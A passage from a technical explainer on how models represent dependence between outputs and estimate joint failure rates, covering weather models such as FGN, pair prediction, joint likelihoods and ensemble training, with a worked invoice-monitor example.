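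This is good evidence that the method improves separate forecasts, but it doesn't show that the method can repair joint ones. The method has no specific rule for "A and B". A user could supply one indirectly, because exactly one of "A and B", "A without B" and "not A" must happen. However, forecasts of 10% for each supplier and 1% for both already satisfy every such rule, so the consistency penalty wouldn't change them. The reviser might still detect that the reasons for both suppliers' forecasts mention the same port. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and their Brier score covers only the original questions, so the training doesn't directly reward the reviser for getting the dependence right.

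### The same mistake in people

People also underestimate dependence when they divide a risk into stages. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people assign a probability to each stage without fully considering what success in all the earlier ones would imply.

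One nomination can't prove that 2% was too low, but dependence between the stages can have a large effect. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The marginal probability of surviving each stage is then 50%, but the probability of surviving all six is 27%. After one success, the probability of surviving the next stage is 82%, and after two it is 89%. An assessor who asks a language model to break a risk into stages should therefore ask for the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones have happened.

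People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The direction of a language model's error therefore can't be predicted from human judgement. But people ignore dependence too, so doing so is not specific to systems trained with a factorised loss. A language model could also have learned to multiply marginals from the many people who do so in its training text.

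None of these studies isolates the training objective as a cause. The experiments on coherence and the ForecastBench results compare finished models, which differ in size, data and training. Potash was inspired by a proposal from LawZero, an AI safety organisation, to penalise inconsistent probabilities during training, but did not test a model trained that way. Yuan and colleagues did train with such a penalty, but only in a second model that revised the forecaster's answers, so their results can't show why the first answers were inconsistent. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same data, scoring each answer separately for some copies and the whole set of answers together for others. They would then need to compare the copies' joint forecasts with outcomes.

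## Learning dependence through shared random inputs

A model trained with a per-output loss can still produce outputs that depend on one another if it takes a random input and uses the same draw for every output. The outputs then vary together from one draw to the next. Several leading AI weather models work this way. Their training loss scores each location separately, yet each forecast they sample is a plausible map of the whole world. However, the dependence comes from how the network uses its random input, and it can be wrong without raising the loss.

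### A score that works with samples

The weather models use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a forecast of a single number. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the number will be at most z, and let y be the outcome. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In other words, the CRPS takes the Brier score of the forecast "at most z" and adds it up over every threshold z. An equivalent formula, the energy score for a single output, needs only samples:

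CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second term rewards spread. For a forecast with no spread, as *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes, the score reduces to the mean absolute error. A network trained on absolute error alone would learn to ignore its random input, because the best it could do is give the median every time.

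Two samples, a and b, are enough to estimate the score during training:

½(|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½|a − b|.

This is zero if the outcome lies between the samples, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. Spreading the samples out makes them more likely to fall on opposite sides of the outcome, but increases the loss when they both fall on the same side. The average loss is lowest when the samples follow the true distribution.

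### Two towns with the same score

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature in two towns. In each town, the departure from normal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's samples follow the same curve. The average CRPS is then 0.564 in each town, however the model links the two.

| How the model uses its random input | Average CRPS in each town | Forecast chance that both towns are more than one standard deviation above normal |
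|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each town | 0.564 | 2.5% |
| One draw with the same effect in both towns | 0.564 | 15.9% |
| One draw with opposite effects | 0.564 | 0% |
| A shared draw plus a smaller separate one (correlation 0.8) | 0.564 | 9.8% |

Only one of these forecasts can have the right joint probability, but they all have the same training loss, so the network's architecture has to make the right one more likely. In the extreme case of a separate model for each location, the forecasts can never be correlated, even if every model minimises its own CRPS.

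Sharing the draw isn't enough either, as the third row shows. A network is more likely to get the direction right if it applies the same weights at every location. A draw then changes how the network responds to a given weather pattern. Neighbouring towns usually have similar patterns, so their forecasts tend to move the same way.

### How FGN shares its noise

Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network) is the best-documented example. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, June 2025) introduced it. FGN predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent weather states, then feeds its prediction back in and repeats this until it has a 15-day forecast. Each step predicts 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a quarter-degree grid, which comes to about 87 million numbers.

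FGN gets all the randomness in a step from a vector of 32 random numbers. It passes this vector to normalisation layers throughout the network, where the vector rescales the signals in the same way at every location. Drawing a new vector therefore amounts to running a slightly different network over the whole globe.

For each training case, FGN draws two noise vectors and makes two forecasts. The loss is the two-sample CRPS at each location, averaged over locations, variables and heights with fixed weights, so no term involves more than one location.

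Alet and colleagues also trained four copies of the network from different starting weights. The noise vector represents randomness in the weather, while differences between the copies represent uncertainty about the model. In their tests, each copy produced 14 of the 56 forecasts in an ensemble. Each forecast used the same copy for all 15 days, with a new noise vector at every step.

### The comparison with GenCast

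GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, is a diffusion model trained explicitly on the joint distribution of the next weather state. Alet and colleagues compared the two on forecasts for 2023.

| What the CRPS measured | FGN's average improvement over GenCast | Share of cases in which FGN was better |
|---|---|---|
| Values at single locations | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| Average over a region | 8.7% | 99.9% |
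| Maximum over a region | 7.5% | 99% |
| Wind speed, calculated from its two components | 4.8% | not given |
| Difference in geopotential (a measure of height) between two pressure levels | 7.8% | not given |

All rows except the first depend on how several outputs vary together. The regions ranged from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across. At short lead times, the improvement was 10.4% for wind speed and 15.6% for the difference in geopotential, but at long lead times it was only 1 to 2%. FGN also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better. Three to five and a half days ahead, its average track was about as accurate as GenCast's at a lead time one day shorter, although part of this advantage came from FGN's shorter time steps.

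The regional scores rule out the worst mistake, which is to treat locations as independent when they are strongly dependent. If 100 locations always had the same temperature and a model treated them as independent, its forecast for their average would have a tenth of the right spread and a CRPS 32% too high. With two locations, the CRPS would be only 2.5% too high. FGN's better forecasts for single locations could easily hide smaller errors in dependence, because the comparison doesn't hold those forecasts fixed, as a shuffle test would. The results show that FGN represents much of the dependence between locations, but not that it does so better than GenCast.

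FGN was also larger, with about 180 million parameters in each of its four copies, compared with GenCast's 57 million in total. Alet and colleagues therefore tested a reduced version with one copy and the same number of layers, layer width and 12-hour steps as GenCast. They also left out FGN's final training stage, in which it makes up to eight steps in a row and the loss scores each one. That stage could teach a network about dependence indirectly, because an implausible map at one step can worsen the forecasts for single locations at the next.

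The reduced version matched or beat GenCast on 91% of single-location scores, with an average improvement of 2.7%, and generally did better on the joint tests too. FGN's size and multi-step training therefore cannot explain all of its success. About 0.1% of the reduced version's forecasts had become physically impossible by day 15. The researchers did not find this fault after multi-step training.

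### What produces the dependence

Alet and colleagues speculate that, with only 32 random numbers and shared weights, the easiest way for the network to do well at every location is to learn how the locations are related. In principle, a complicated enough function could turn 32 random numbers into millions of values that look unrelated. Their ablations varied model size, the number of copies and the multi-step training, but not how many random numbers the network receives or where they enter it.

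Other models suggest that the vector doesn't need to be so small. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, trained a version of NVIDIA's Atlas model with CRPS and 3,328 random numbers. Its forecasts were better than GenCast's about eight to ten days ahead and worse in the first two days. AIFS-ENS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses noise that varies by location, but its network can still link the forecasts by passing information between locations.

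Neither model isolates the effect of the noise, because both were also trained with a modified loss. Kossaifi and colleagues added a term that scores patterns of different sizes across the globe, and Adamov and colleagues describe the loss for AIFS-ENS as weighted by location and spatial scale. To isolate the effect of the noise, researchers would need to train networks on the plain CRPS that differ only in the size of the noise vector and in whether the noise is shared or local.

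Some FGN forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Alet and colleagues suspect that the 32-number noise vector makes the forecasts at neighbouring locations too dependent on each other, and that a slightly longer vector might help.

### Later models trained the same way

Other groups have adopted the method. *CRPS-LAM* (Larsson, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2025) applies it to regional weather forecasts. *U-Cast* (2026) replaces the noise vector with dropout and reports that this improves the CRPS. *STIPP* cautions that forecasting for individual weather stations may need a different strategy from global forecasting, and tries both CRPS and the energy score as training losses.

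Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, retrained FGN's architecture on a much coarser grid. They found that CRPS training works less well when a single step covers several days. With steps of three or five days, their models began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new data.

Their remedy was to also give the network a copy of the future weather during training, with varying amounts of noise added, and have it predict the clean version. This improved the CRPS of the FGN architecture by 0.8% for 12-hour steps and 9.4% for three-day steps. These scores are computed at single locations, so they don't show whether the dependence improved too.

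The most informative follow-up is FGN's successor, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). This larger Google model also predicts rainfall and temperatures at weather stations. When the researchers averaged its rainfall forecasts over larger regions, they found no systematic loss of skill relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The station forecasts had a more serious fault. Each sample tended to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe at once. This error changed every six hours, when the model drew a new noise vector, and the temperatures jumped. The median and other statistics for single locations were largely unaffected. Rasp and colleagues attribute such faults, and the honeycomb patterns, to a loss that lets the model "cheat" on how locations vary together to score better at each one. Using these samples to estimate how often two distant cities are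 both unusually warm would probably give too high a figure.

### The same idea across inputs

A shared random draw can also link predictions for different inputs. Let z be an index, such as the number of a network in an ensemble. The joint prediction for τ inputs is then

P(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) = average over z of [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z) ].

The Neural Testbed uses this calculation, which multiplies first and averages afterwards. In a deep ensemble, each value of z selects one of the separately trained networks. In an epistemic neural network, z is a random vector that a single network takes as an extra input. To sample outcomes from either, a developer draws one value of z, uses it to predict the failure probability for every input in the batch, and then draws each input's outcome separately from its predicted probability.

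Drawing a new z for each input is a mistake. Suppose an ensemble has ten networks. One predicts that a new supplier uses the odd layout, so it gives a particular field a 0.55 chance of error on every invoice, and the other nine give it 0.05. With z held fixed, the chance of an error in that field on both of two invoices is 3.25%, which is correct. With a new z for each invoice, it falls to 1%. The chance of an error on each invoice is still 10%, so tests on single invoices won't reveal the mistake. It is easy to make with dropout, because standard code draws a new mask for every input in a batch.

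How long a random draw should be kept depends on what it represents. A draw that represents a belief about a supplier should stay fixed across all that supplier's invoices, while one that represents a smudge on a scan should affect only the fields on that page. FGN uses both kinds of draw, keeping the same copy of the network for a whole forecast but changing the noise vector at every step. A river-flow model in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) instead shares one noise vector across all locations and lead times, which can link errors across days as well as locations.

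WeatherNext 3 uses two separately trained networks instead of four, and adds dropout to represent uncertainty about the model. In training, both samples for a case share one dropout mask, so the network can't lower its loss through differences between masks. After training, every forecast uses a new mask at each step. This widens the ensemble, which helps because the network learned how much spread to produce from training cases, where its errors are smaller than on new cases. But a mask that changes every six hours can't represent a model error that lasts through the whole forecast.

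The members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, so training doesn't optimise how much they disagree. On the Neural Testbed, the members of ordinary ensembles agreed so closely that they added little dependence. A small ensemble also represents unlikely possibilities badly. If each of four networks has a 1% chance of learning some alternative explanation of the data, about 96% of ensembles will leave it out, and the rest will give it a weight of at least 25%.

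### Too much dependence, or too little

A shared draw can make independent outputs move together, as WeatherNext 3's station forecasts show. The invoice monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose it takes a random input that all ten fields share, and its loss scores each field's average prediction over many draws. The loss would be the same in all three of these cases:

| Error probability that each draw gives every field | One named field wrong | Two named fields wrong | All ten wrong |
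|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.10 | 10% | 1% | one in ten billion |
| 0.55 in a tenth of draws, otherwise 0.05 | 10% | 3.25% | 0.025% |
| 1 in a tenth of draws, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second row is correct. In the third, the monitor's estimate of the chance that all ten fields are wrong is about 400 times too high. Developers can look for this fault by checking whether pairs of outputs that should be unrelated, such as temperatures on opposite sides of the world, are correlated in the model's samples.

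The opposite fault occurs when a common cause is rare. If a model correctly produces a cause in one sample out of 1,000, about 95% of its 56-member ensembles won't contain it. An assessor who counts joint failures in an ensemble without the cause will miss every failure that requires it. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the cause at least once.

Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never learned the cause, and CRPS penalises that failure only slightly. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, forecasting zero instead of p raises the average score by only p². When p is 0.001, this adds 0.000001 to an unavoidable score of about 0.001. Log loss for the same forecast would be infinite the first time the event happened.

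The published tests are weak evidence about rare joint events. FGN matched or beat GenCast at predicting extreme heat and wind at single locations, but its regional scores average over all kinds of weather. Rasp and colleagues did not test WeatherNext 3's forecasts of rain heavier than 4 millimetres in six hours, because there were too few correct forecasts for a reliable evaluation.

An assessor who already knows of a rare cause doesn't have to wait for a model to sample it. They can test the system on cases where the cause is present, then multiply the joint failure rate in those cases by the probability of the cause. For two invoice fields, testing only on odd layouts gives 3.025%, nearly all of the true joint failure rate of 3.25%.

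## Training with joint objectives

Weather models such as FGN get the dependence between their outputs from the design of the network, and their training loss can't correct that dependence when it is wrong. A joint objective can, because its value depends on how several outputs vary together. Some joint objectives help a model estimate how often failures coincide, while others aim to make them coincide less often. A better estimate doesn't prevent failures by itself. Correcting the invoice monitor's estimate of how often two fields are both wrong from 1% of invoices to 3.25% leaves as many errors in the invoices as before.

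| Objective | Data it needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting pairs of responses | Two independent responses to each input | A second label for every input | Says nothing certain about three or more responses |
| Joint likelihood | Cases with every output labelled | A more complex output layer | The wrong form of dependence |
| Energy or variogram score | Cases with every output labelled | Several samples per case | A weak signal about dependence |
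| Reward for a set of answers | A way to score the whole set | Many answers per question | A high reward without fewer joint failures |
| Penalty for shared errors | Labelled cases that all the models see | Training the models together | Individual models get worse |

### Two responses to one input

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent responses to the same input, such as the labels that two people gave one image. The model predicts the first response, then predicts the second given the first. If the first response improves the second prediction, the model was missing something about the input, because the first response wouldn't help a model that already had the true probabilities.

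Suppose a company runs its extraction system twice on every invoice, with fresh random choices each time. Let r be the chance that a run gets a particular field wrong on a given invoice. Given the invoice, the two runs are independent, so both are wrong with probability r². As with two invoices from one supplier, a monitor that cannot see the layout should predict the averages, 0.10 for one error and 0.0325 for two. The covariance is the second number minus the square of the first:

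average of r² − (average of r)² = variance of r = 0.0225.

The square root of the covariance, 0.15, is the typical distance between the monitor's prediction of 0.10 and an invoice's true error rate. If every invoice had a 10% error rate, the covariance would be zero, although each run would be just as hard to predict. The covariance therefore measures uncertainty about an invoice's error rate and excludes the randomness of individual runs.

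Johnson and colleagues prove the general version for any finite set of responses. A pair model is calibrated if its predictions equal the true pair probabilities, averaged over the inputs it treats alike. For such a model and any two responses y and y′,

p̂(y, y′ | x) − p̂(y | x) × p̂(y′ | x) = covariance of p(y | X) and p(y′ | X),

where p̂ is the model's prediction, p is the true probability and X ranges over the inputs that the model treats like x. The theorem also works in reverse, since the correct averages and covariances determine the pair model completely. Training needs only the ordinary log loss on pairs, which is lowest when the pair probabilities are correct.

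Calculating the variance for a single response takes two predictions. For the monitor, the variance is 0.10 × (0.325 − 0.10) = 0.0225, where 0.10 is the predicted chance of an error and 0.325 is the predicted chance of a second error after a first. The variance also limits how often the model can be badly wrong. Here, the prediction can be off by 0.47 or more on at most 10% of invoices. The actual gap is 0.45 on exactly 10% of them.

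As with systems, the rates at which pairs of runs fail together do not determine how often three runs all fail. The covariance between runs also omits anything that links the fields within one run, such as a crash halfway down the page. A model of several fields on one invoice needs a joint likelihood to capture those links.

### Why one response per input is not enough

If the company runs its system only once per invoice, the monitor records errors in a tenth of the invoices that look alike. It would record the same data if every such invoice had a 10% error rate, so no choice of loss can distinguish the two situations.

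Copying the single response to make a pair doesn't help either. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend pair prediction to numerical outputs and prove that a model trained on copies learns only the total uncertainty. For the invoice field, that total is

average of r(1 − r) + variance of r = 0.0675 + 0.0225 = 0.09.

If every invoice had a 10% error rate, the two terms would be 0.09 and zero, with the same total. Foglia and colleagues point out that laboratories often repeat their measurements anyway, so they may need little extra work to collect real pairs.

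A check on the model's reported uncertainty has the same limit. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for models that report a distribution of possible probabilities for each input. The test groups inputs with the same report and checks whether the event's frequency matches the mean of that distribution. If the event happens for 10% of invoices, a monitor that reports "exactly 0.10" for every invoice passes, and so does one that reports "0.55 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.05", because both reports have a mean of 0.10. The test needs only one outcome per input, but it cannot show which spread is right.

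Paired outcomes can. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a wrong run and 0 for a right one, and let p̂ be the monitor's prediction. Because the runs are independent given the invoice, the average of

(y₁ − p̂) × (y₂ − p̂)

equals the average squared gap between p̂ and the true probability. For yes-or-no responses, Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct a model's reported variance, and the resulting guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

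### How well pair prediction works

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. The two should be nearly equal if the method is trustworthy.

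| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, a network with a built-in uncertainty estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

All three methods were 94.9% accurate on the original images. The ensemble's members made the same errors, so its variance was the same in both versions even though its error nearly tripled.

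The two SNGP rows are close to a controlled comparison. Both models used the same kind of network and pairs of labels from the same people, but the ordinary model treated the two labels as separate examples. The pair model differed in both its loss and its output layer. On this small dataset, the pair models sometimes predicted negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a small penalty to discourage them.

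They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, with two statements for each question. They measured the model's confidence in a statement by dividing the probability it gave the statement by the probability it gave the same statement after already seeing it. For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the statement is false. The limit usually held, but for some statements the ratio was above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. The extreme values tended to follow malformed statements. Calibration is evidently much harder to achieve over pairs of whole texts than over pairs of image labels.

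### Likelihoods for all the outputs at once

A joint likelihood scores the probability that a model gives to all the outputs together. The autoregressive loss is one example. Another uses a hidden variable z, which all the outputs share:

−log [ sum over z of p(z | x) × p(y₁ | x, z) × … × p(yₙ | x, z) ].

The outputs are dependent unless z is known. The invoice monitor needs only two values of z, so it computes 21 numbers for each invoice: the probability of the first value, and ten error probabilities under each value. Its best possible loss is about 4.0 bits per invoice, compared with 4.7 bits for ten separate predictions.

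The data must include invoices with all ten fields checked. If one reviewer checks dates on some invoices and another checks totals on others, the records can't be used to estimate how often both are wrong on the same invoice. Checking only two fields per invoice is not enough to estimate joint errors across all ten, because odd layouts and unreadable invoices give the same results for every pair of fields.

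Training can also leave the hidden variable unused. If the network starts with identical predictions for both values of z, each update changes them equally and they never separate, so developers have to make the starting predictions different. If the hidden variable has many dimensions, the sum becomes an integral that usually takes too much computation to evaluate exactly.

For numerical outputs, a developer can use a multivariate normal distribution with a low-rank covariance. A few shared factors move many outputs together, and each output also has some variation of its own. With 10,000 locations and ten factors, this takes 110,000 numbers, whereas a full covariance matrix takes about 50 million. The low-rank form assumes that a few broad causes explain most of the dependence, so it doesn't capture strong links between particular neighbours well.

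A copula adds dependence to marginals that a developer may have trained separately. The loss for numerical outputs then has two parts:

−log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = sum of the marginal log losses − log c,

where c is the copula's density at the outcome. A perfect copula lowers the average loss by exactly the total correlation. A poor choice of copula can still be far off for rare events, as the Gaussian copula was for ten invoice systems.

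### DA-DLM and the links between tokens

DA-DLM, which Ji and colleagues built in 2026, applies a joint likelihood to masked diffusion. It builds on block diffusion, which generates text one block at a time, filling in each block over several steps. Ordinary block diffusion predicts each masked token in the block separately.

DA-DLM gives each masked position four candidates, and each candidate has its own distribution over tokens. The network also computes the probability of moving from each candidate to each candidate at the next position. A path selects one candidate per position. The loss adds up the probability of the correct tokens over all paths:

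−log [ sum over paths of P(path) × P(correct tokens | path) ].

The path is a shared hidden variable. In the "New York" example, one candidate for the first position would produce "New" and another "Los". The "New" candidate would always lead to a candidate for "York", and the "Los" candidate to one for "Angeles", so "New Angeles" would have zero probability. Once the model has filled in a token, that position has a single candidate and every path goes through it.

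A block of 16 masked tokens has about four billion paths. Because the links join only neighbouring positions, a left-to-right calculation can sum over all the paths with about 16 operations per position. The same design limits the dependence the model can represent within one step. The left half of a block can carry at most 2 bits of information about the right half, because that information has to pass through a choice among four candidates.

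Ji and colleagues compared DA-DLM with ordinary block diffusion, using the same data and training recipe. The table gives MAUVE scores for blocks of 16 tokens. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and its maximum is 1.

| Steps per block | Block diffusion | DA-DLM |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| 16, with a random number of tokens in each | 0.535 | 0.786 |
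| 12 | 0.335 | 0.653 |
| 8 | 0.105 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

An autoregressive model scored 0.981. DA-DLM's advantage was greatest at intermediate speeds, and both models failed at four steps. A language model judge also chose DA-DLM more often, in 52% of decided comparisons when tokens were generated one at a time and in 65% with 16 steps. On two summarisation tasks, the differences were small, and DA-DLM roughly matched the autoregressive model while producing more tokens per step.

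DA-DLM had only about 2% more parameters, and each step took only 5 to 7% longer. Its loss on held-out blocks of 16 tokens was 2.92, compared with 3.11 for block diffusion.

Some of this gain may not come from modelling dependence. Having four candidates per position also makes each separate prediction more flexible, and DA-DLM did slightly better even when it filled in one token at a time. The much larger gap at 16 and 12 steps is better evidence that the links help. Sampling each position's candidate independently, as in a shuffle test, would show how much the links contribute.

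The models were small, and Ji and colleagues did not test them on mathematics or code. They measured text quality, so the results don't show whether DA-DLM gives accurate probabilities for several errors occurring together. The paper also describes two earlier ways of adding dependence to a diffusion model's separate predictions. One uses a pretrained autoregressive model during generation, and the other adds a fixed probabilistic model. Ji and colleagues say that in both, the added dependence does not adapt to the tokens already filled in.

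### Multivariate scores as losses

A model that only produces samples can't use a joint likelihood, but it can train on the energy score. With two samples a and b, the loss is

½(‖a − y‖ + ‖b − y‖) − ½‖a − b‖,

where each distance covers all the outputs together. FGN's loss has the same form but measures the distance at each location separately. The difference matters for the two towns whose forecasts had identical CRPS. Suppose their temperatures have a true correlation of 0.8:

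| How the model uses its random input | CRPS, both towns added | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct correlation of 0.8 | 1.128 | 0.843 |
| One draw with the same effect in both towns | 1.128 | 0.855 |
| A separate draw for each town | 1.128 | 0.868 |
| One draw with opposite effects | 1.128 | 0.973 |

The energy score is lowest for the correct forecast, but treating the towns as independent raises it by only 3%. A model can easily gain more by improving its forecasts for individual towns. In tests by Marcotte and colleagues, the energy score also often missed errors in dependence that the log score detected. A score that needs many cases to detect an error will also tend to give a noisy training signal about it.

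The energy score takes little more computation than CRPS. The variogram score has one term for every pair of outputs, so there are 45 terms for ten fields but almost four quadrillion for FGN's 87 million outputs. Developers would have to limit it to selected pairs and combine it with a marginal score.

*STIPP* used the energy score as a training loss for weather stations. The energy score is less useful for yes-or-no outputs such as the invoice fields. A small change in the network usually leaves a sampled "right" or "wrong" unchanged, so the samples provide no gradient for training. A joint log loss avoids this problem.

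### Rewards for a set of answers

Reinforcement learning can score several answers together. Andrews and Sarkar propose using their Dutch-book calculation as the reward, so that a model gets a higher reward when a bettor could make less guaranteed profit from its stated probabilities. They argue that this reward may be less noisy than one from a learned reward model, because a linear program computes it exactly. It can also be computed without knowing the outcomes. They have not trained a model with it.

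If the coherence reward were used alone, a model could maximise it with inaccurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who assigns probability one to a single outcome is coherent, however unlikely the outcome. Multiplying the marginals also gives coherent forecasts, even when the failures are dependent. To learn the right dependence, the model also needs a proper score on events whose outcomes are known, such as the log of the probability it gave to the combination that occurred (both failures, only the first, only the second, or neither).

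Researchers have tested other set-level rewards. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward a set of answers with the product of two numbers, its average correctness and the diversity of its reasoning. Another language model groups the answers by strategy to measure the diversity. Training works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to a question, for example eight.
2. Form sets of a fixed size. Eight answers make 70 sets of four.
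3. Score each set and subtract the average score.
4. Credit each answer with the average result of the sets that contain it.

The method can give credit to a wrong answer if it uses a new approach. It raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, by up to 20% on mathematics tests, so all k attempts failed together less often.

The attempts are still independent draws from one model, so if each fails on a question with probability θ, all k fail with probability θᵏ. Diversity helps by lowering θ on questions that the model would otherwise always get wrong. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its questions and always fails on the rest. Four attempts all fail on 50% of questions. A model that succeeds half the time on every question has the same average accuracy, but its four attempts all fail only about 6% of the time.

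*Poly-EPO* does not reward "at least one right" directly, and the two goals can conflict. If diversity were the number of strategies divided by the number of answers, four right answers with one strategy would score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. One right answer among four with different strategies would score the same. Both sets contain a right answer, but a user who sees only one answer would much prefer the first set.

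*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead trains a model to list several plausible answers in a single response. Each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating a likely mistake. On medical and general question-answering tests, this method found correct answers that ordinary reinforcement learning missed, and used fewer tokens in total. Models trained to give one answer still had more accurate top answers.

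### Training models to fail on different cases

A team in Wuppertal tried to reduce shared failures between separate networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, were interested in self-driving cars, where redundant systems would make safety much easier to demonstrate if their errors were independent. Even a weak correlation removes most of this benefit. If two systems each fail with a small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with probability of about

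p² + ρp.

With p at one in a million and ρ at 0.01, the two models fail together about once in 100 million cases, compared with once in a trillion if their failures were independent.

The experiments used small networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights barely affected the correlation between two networks' errors, which was about 0.71 for letters. Training the networks on different data lowered it to 0.58. Those networks were also less accurate, by about six percentage points on photographs. According to the paper, every network trained on half of the data, so the amount of data would not explain this gap. The effect of using different data is therefore uncertain.

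Gottschalk and colleagues then trained the networks together. Whenever one network chose a wrong class, the loss penalised the other for giving that class a high probability. The table shows their results for five networks on letters.

| Weight of the penalty | Average correlation of errors | Accuracy of the individual networks | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training, no penalty | 0.67 | 91% | 4% |
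| 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 7% |

If the five networks had failed independently at their usual rate of 9%, all five would have been wrong on only about six letters in a million. The moderate penalty slightly reduced joint failures. The heavy penalty lowered the correlation further but produced more joint failures, because four of the five networks became much less accurate. A lower correlation is therefore evidence of fewer joint failures only if individual accuracy does not fall.

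The penalty also discourages only joint failures in which two networks make the same mistake, so both can still be wrong in different ways. The team tried another loss that penalised the correlation of errors directly. This produced negative correlations but improved the combined results even less.

Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation more than any useful penalty did. When each network saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation was about 0.24 without special training, and adding the penalty did not help further. The networks were less accurate on this task, with individual error rates of 18% to 30%. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

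Joint training can even produce diversity that has no value. For numerical predictions f₁, …, fₙ with average f̄, the squared error of the average satisfies

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term is a common measure of diversity. Suppose two networks both correctly predict 10. If one adds 5 to its prediction and the other subtracts 5, their average is still 10, so a loss on the average doesn't change. Measured diversity rises from 0 to 25, but so does each network's own squared error. Both networks are now wrong, so neither can serve as a backup for the other. Developers can detect this by testing each network alone and counting the cases where all of them fail.

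### A choice for the invoice monitor

The Wuppertal experiments with the penalty change only the training objective and count joint failures, but they study reducing failures rather than estimating their probability. None of the experiments on better estimates changes only the loss and then compares predicted joint failure probabilities with outcomes. A company that wants its monitor to estimate the chance that several fields are wrong would have to run that comparison itself.

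It should first try to make the layout visible to the monitor, because separate predictions may then be enough. If that fails, it needs invoices with all ten fields checked and the supplier recorded. If it collects ten invoices from each of 900 suppliers, for example, it can use 500 suppliers for training, 100 for choosing between models and 300 for a final test. Keeping each supplier in one group prevents the monitor from being tested on layouts it has already seen.

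A model with a shared hidden variable, trained on the joint log loss, suits this task because it gives the probability for any group of fields by a short sum, whereas an autoregressive monitor may have to add up the probabilities of hundreds of strings. The company should train versions with one, two, three and four hidden values. The version with one value predicts each field separately and serves as the baseline. The company should stop training each version when its joint loss on the 100 suppliers stops falling, then keep the smallest version whose loss is within one standard error of the best.

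The final test compares the chosen monitor with the baseline and with its own shuffled predictions, using the joint log loss. It also counts the events that matter. Among 3,000 test invoices, the expected numbers are:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Odd layouts | Unreadable invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named fields both wrong | 30 | 98 | 98 |
| Five or more fields wrong | 5 | 222 | 82 |
| All ten wrong | 0 | 1 | 81 |

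The first row can expose a monitor that ignores dependence, and the other two can expose one that has learned the wrong kind of dependence. A single invoice with ten errors is not enough to confirm a rate of 0.025%. The company would need several thousand invoices with odd layouts to confirm it, since all ten fields are wrong on about one in 400 of those.

The company can stop collecting data when its estimate is precise enough for the decision. If each supplier always uses the same layout, the standard error for the two named fields is about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.1% to 4.4%. That is precise enough if the company's limit is 5%, but not if it is 4%. If the monitor's prediction falls outside the interval, the company should use the counted rate until it has a better monitor and new suppliers to test that monitor on.

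The company should focus on the odd layouts to reduce the number of fields that both extraction systems misread. Halving one system's error rate on those layouts, from 55% to 27.5%, would lower the joint failure rate from 3.25% to about 1.7%.
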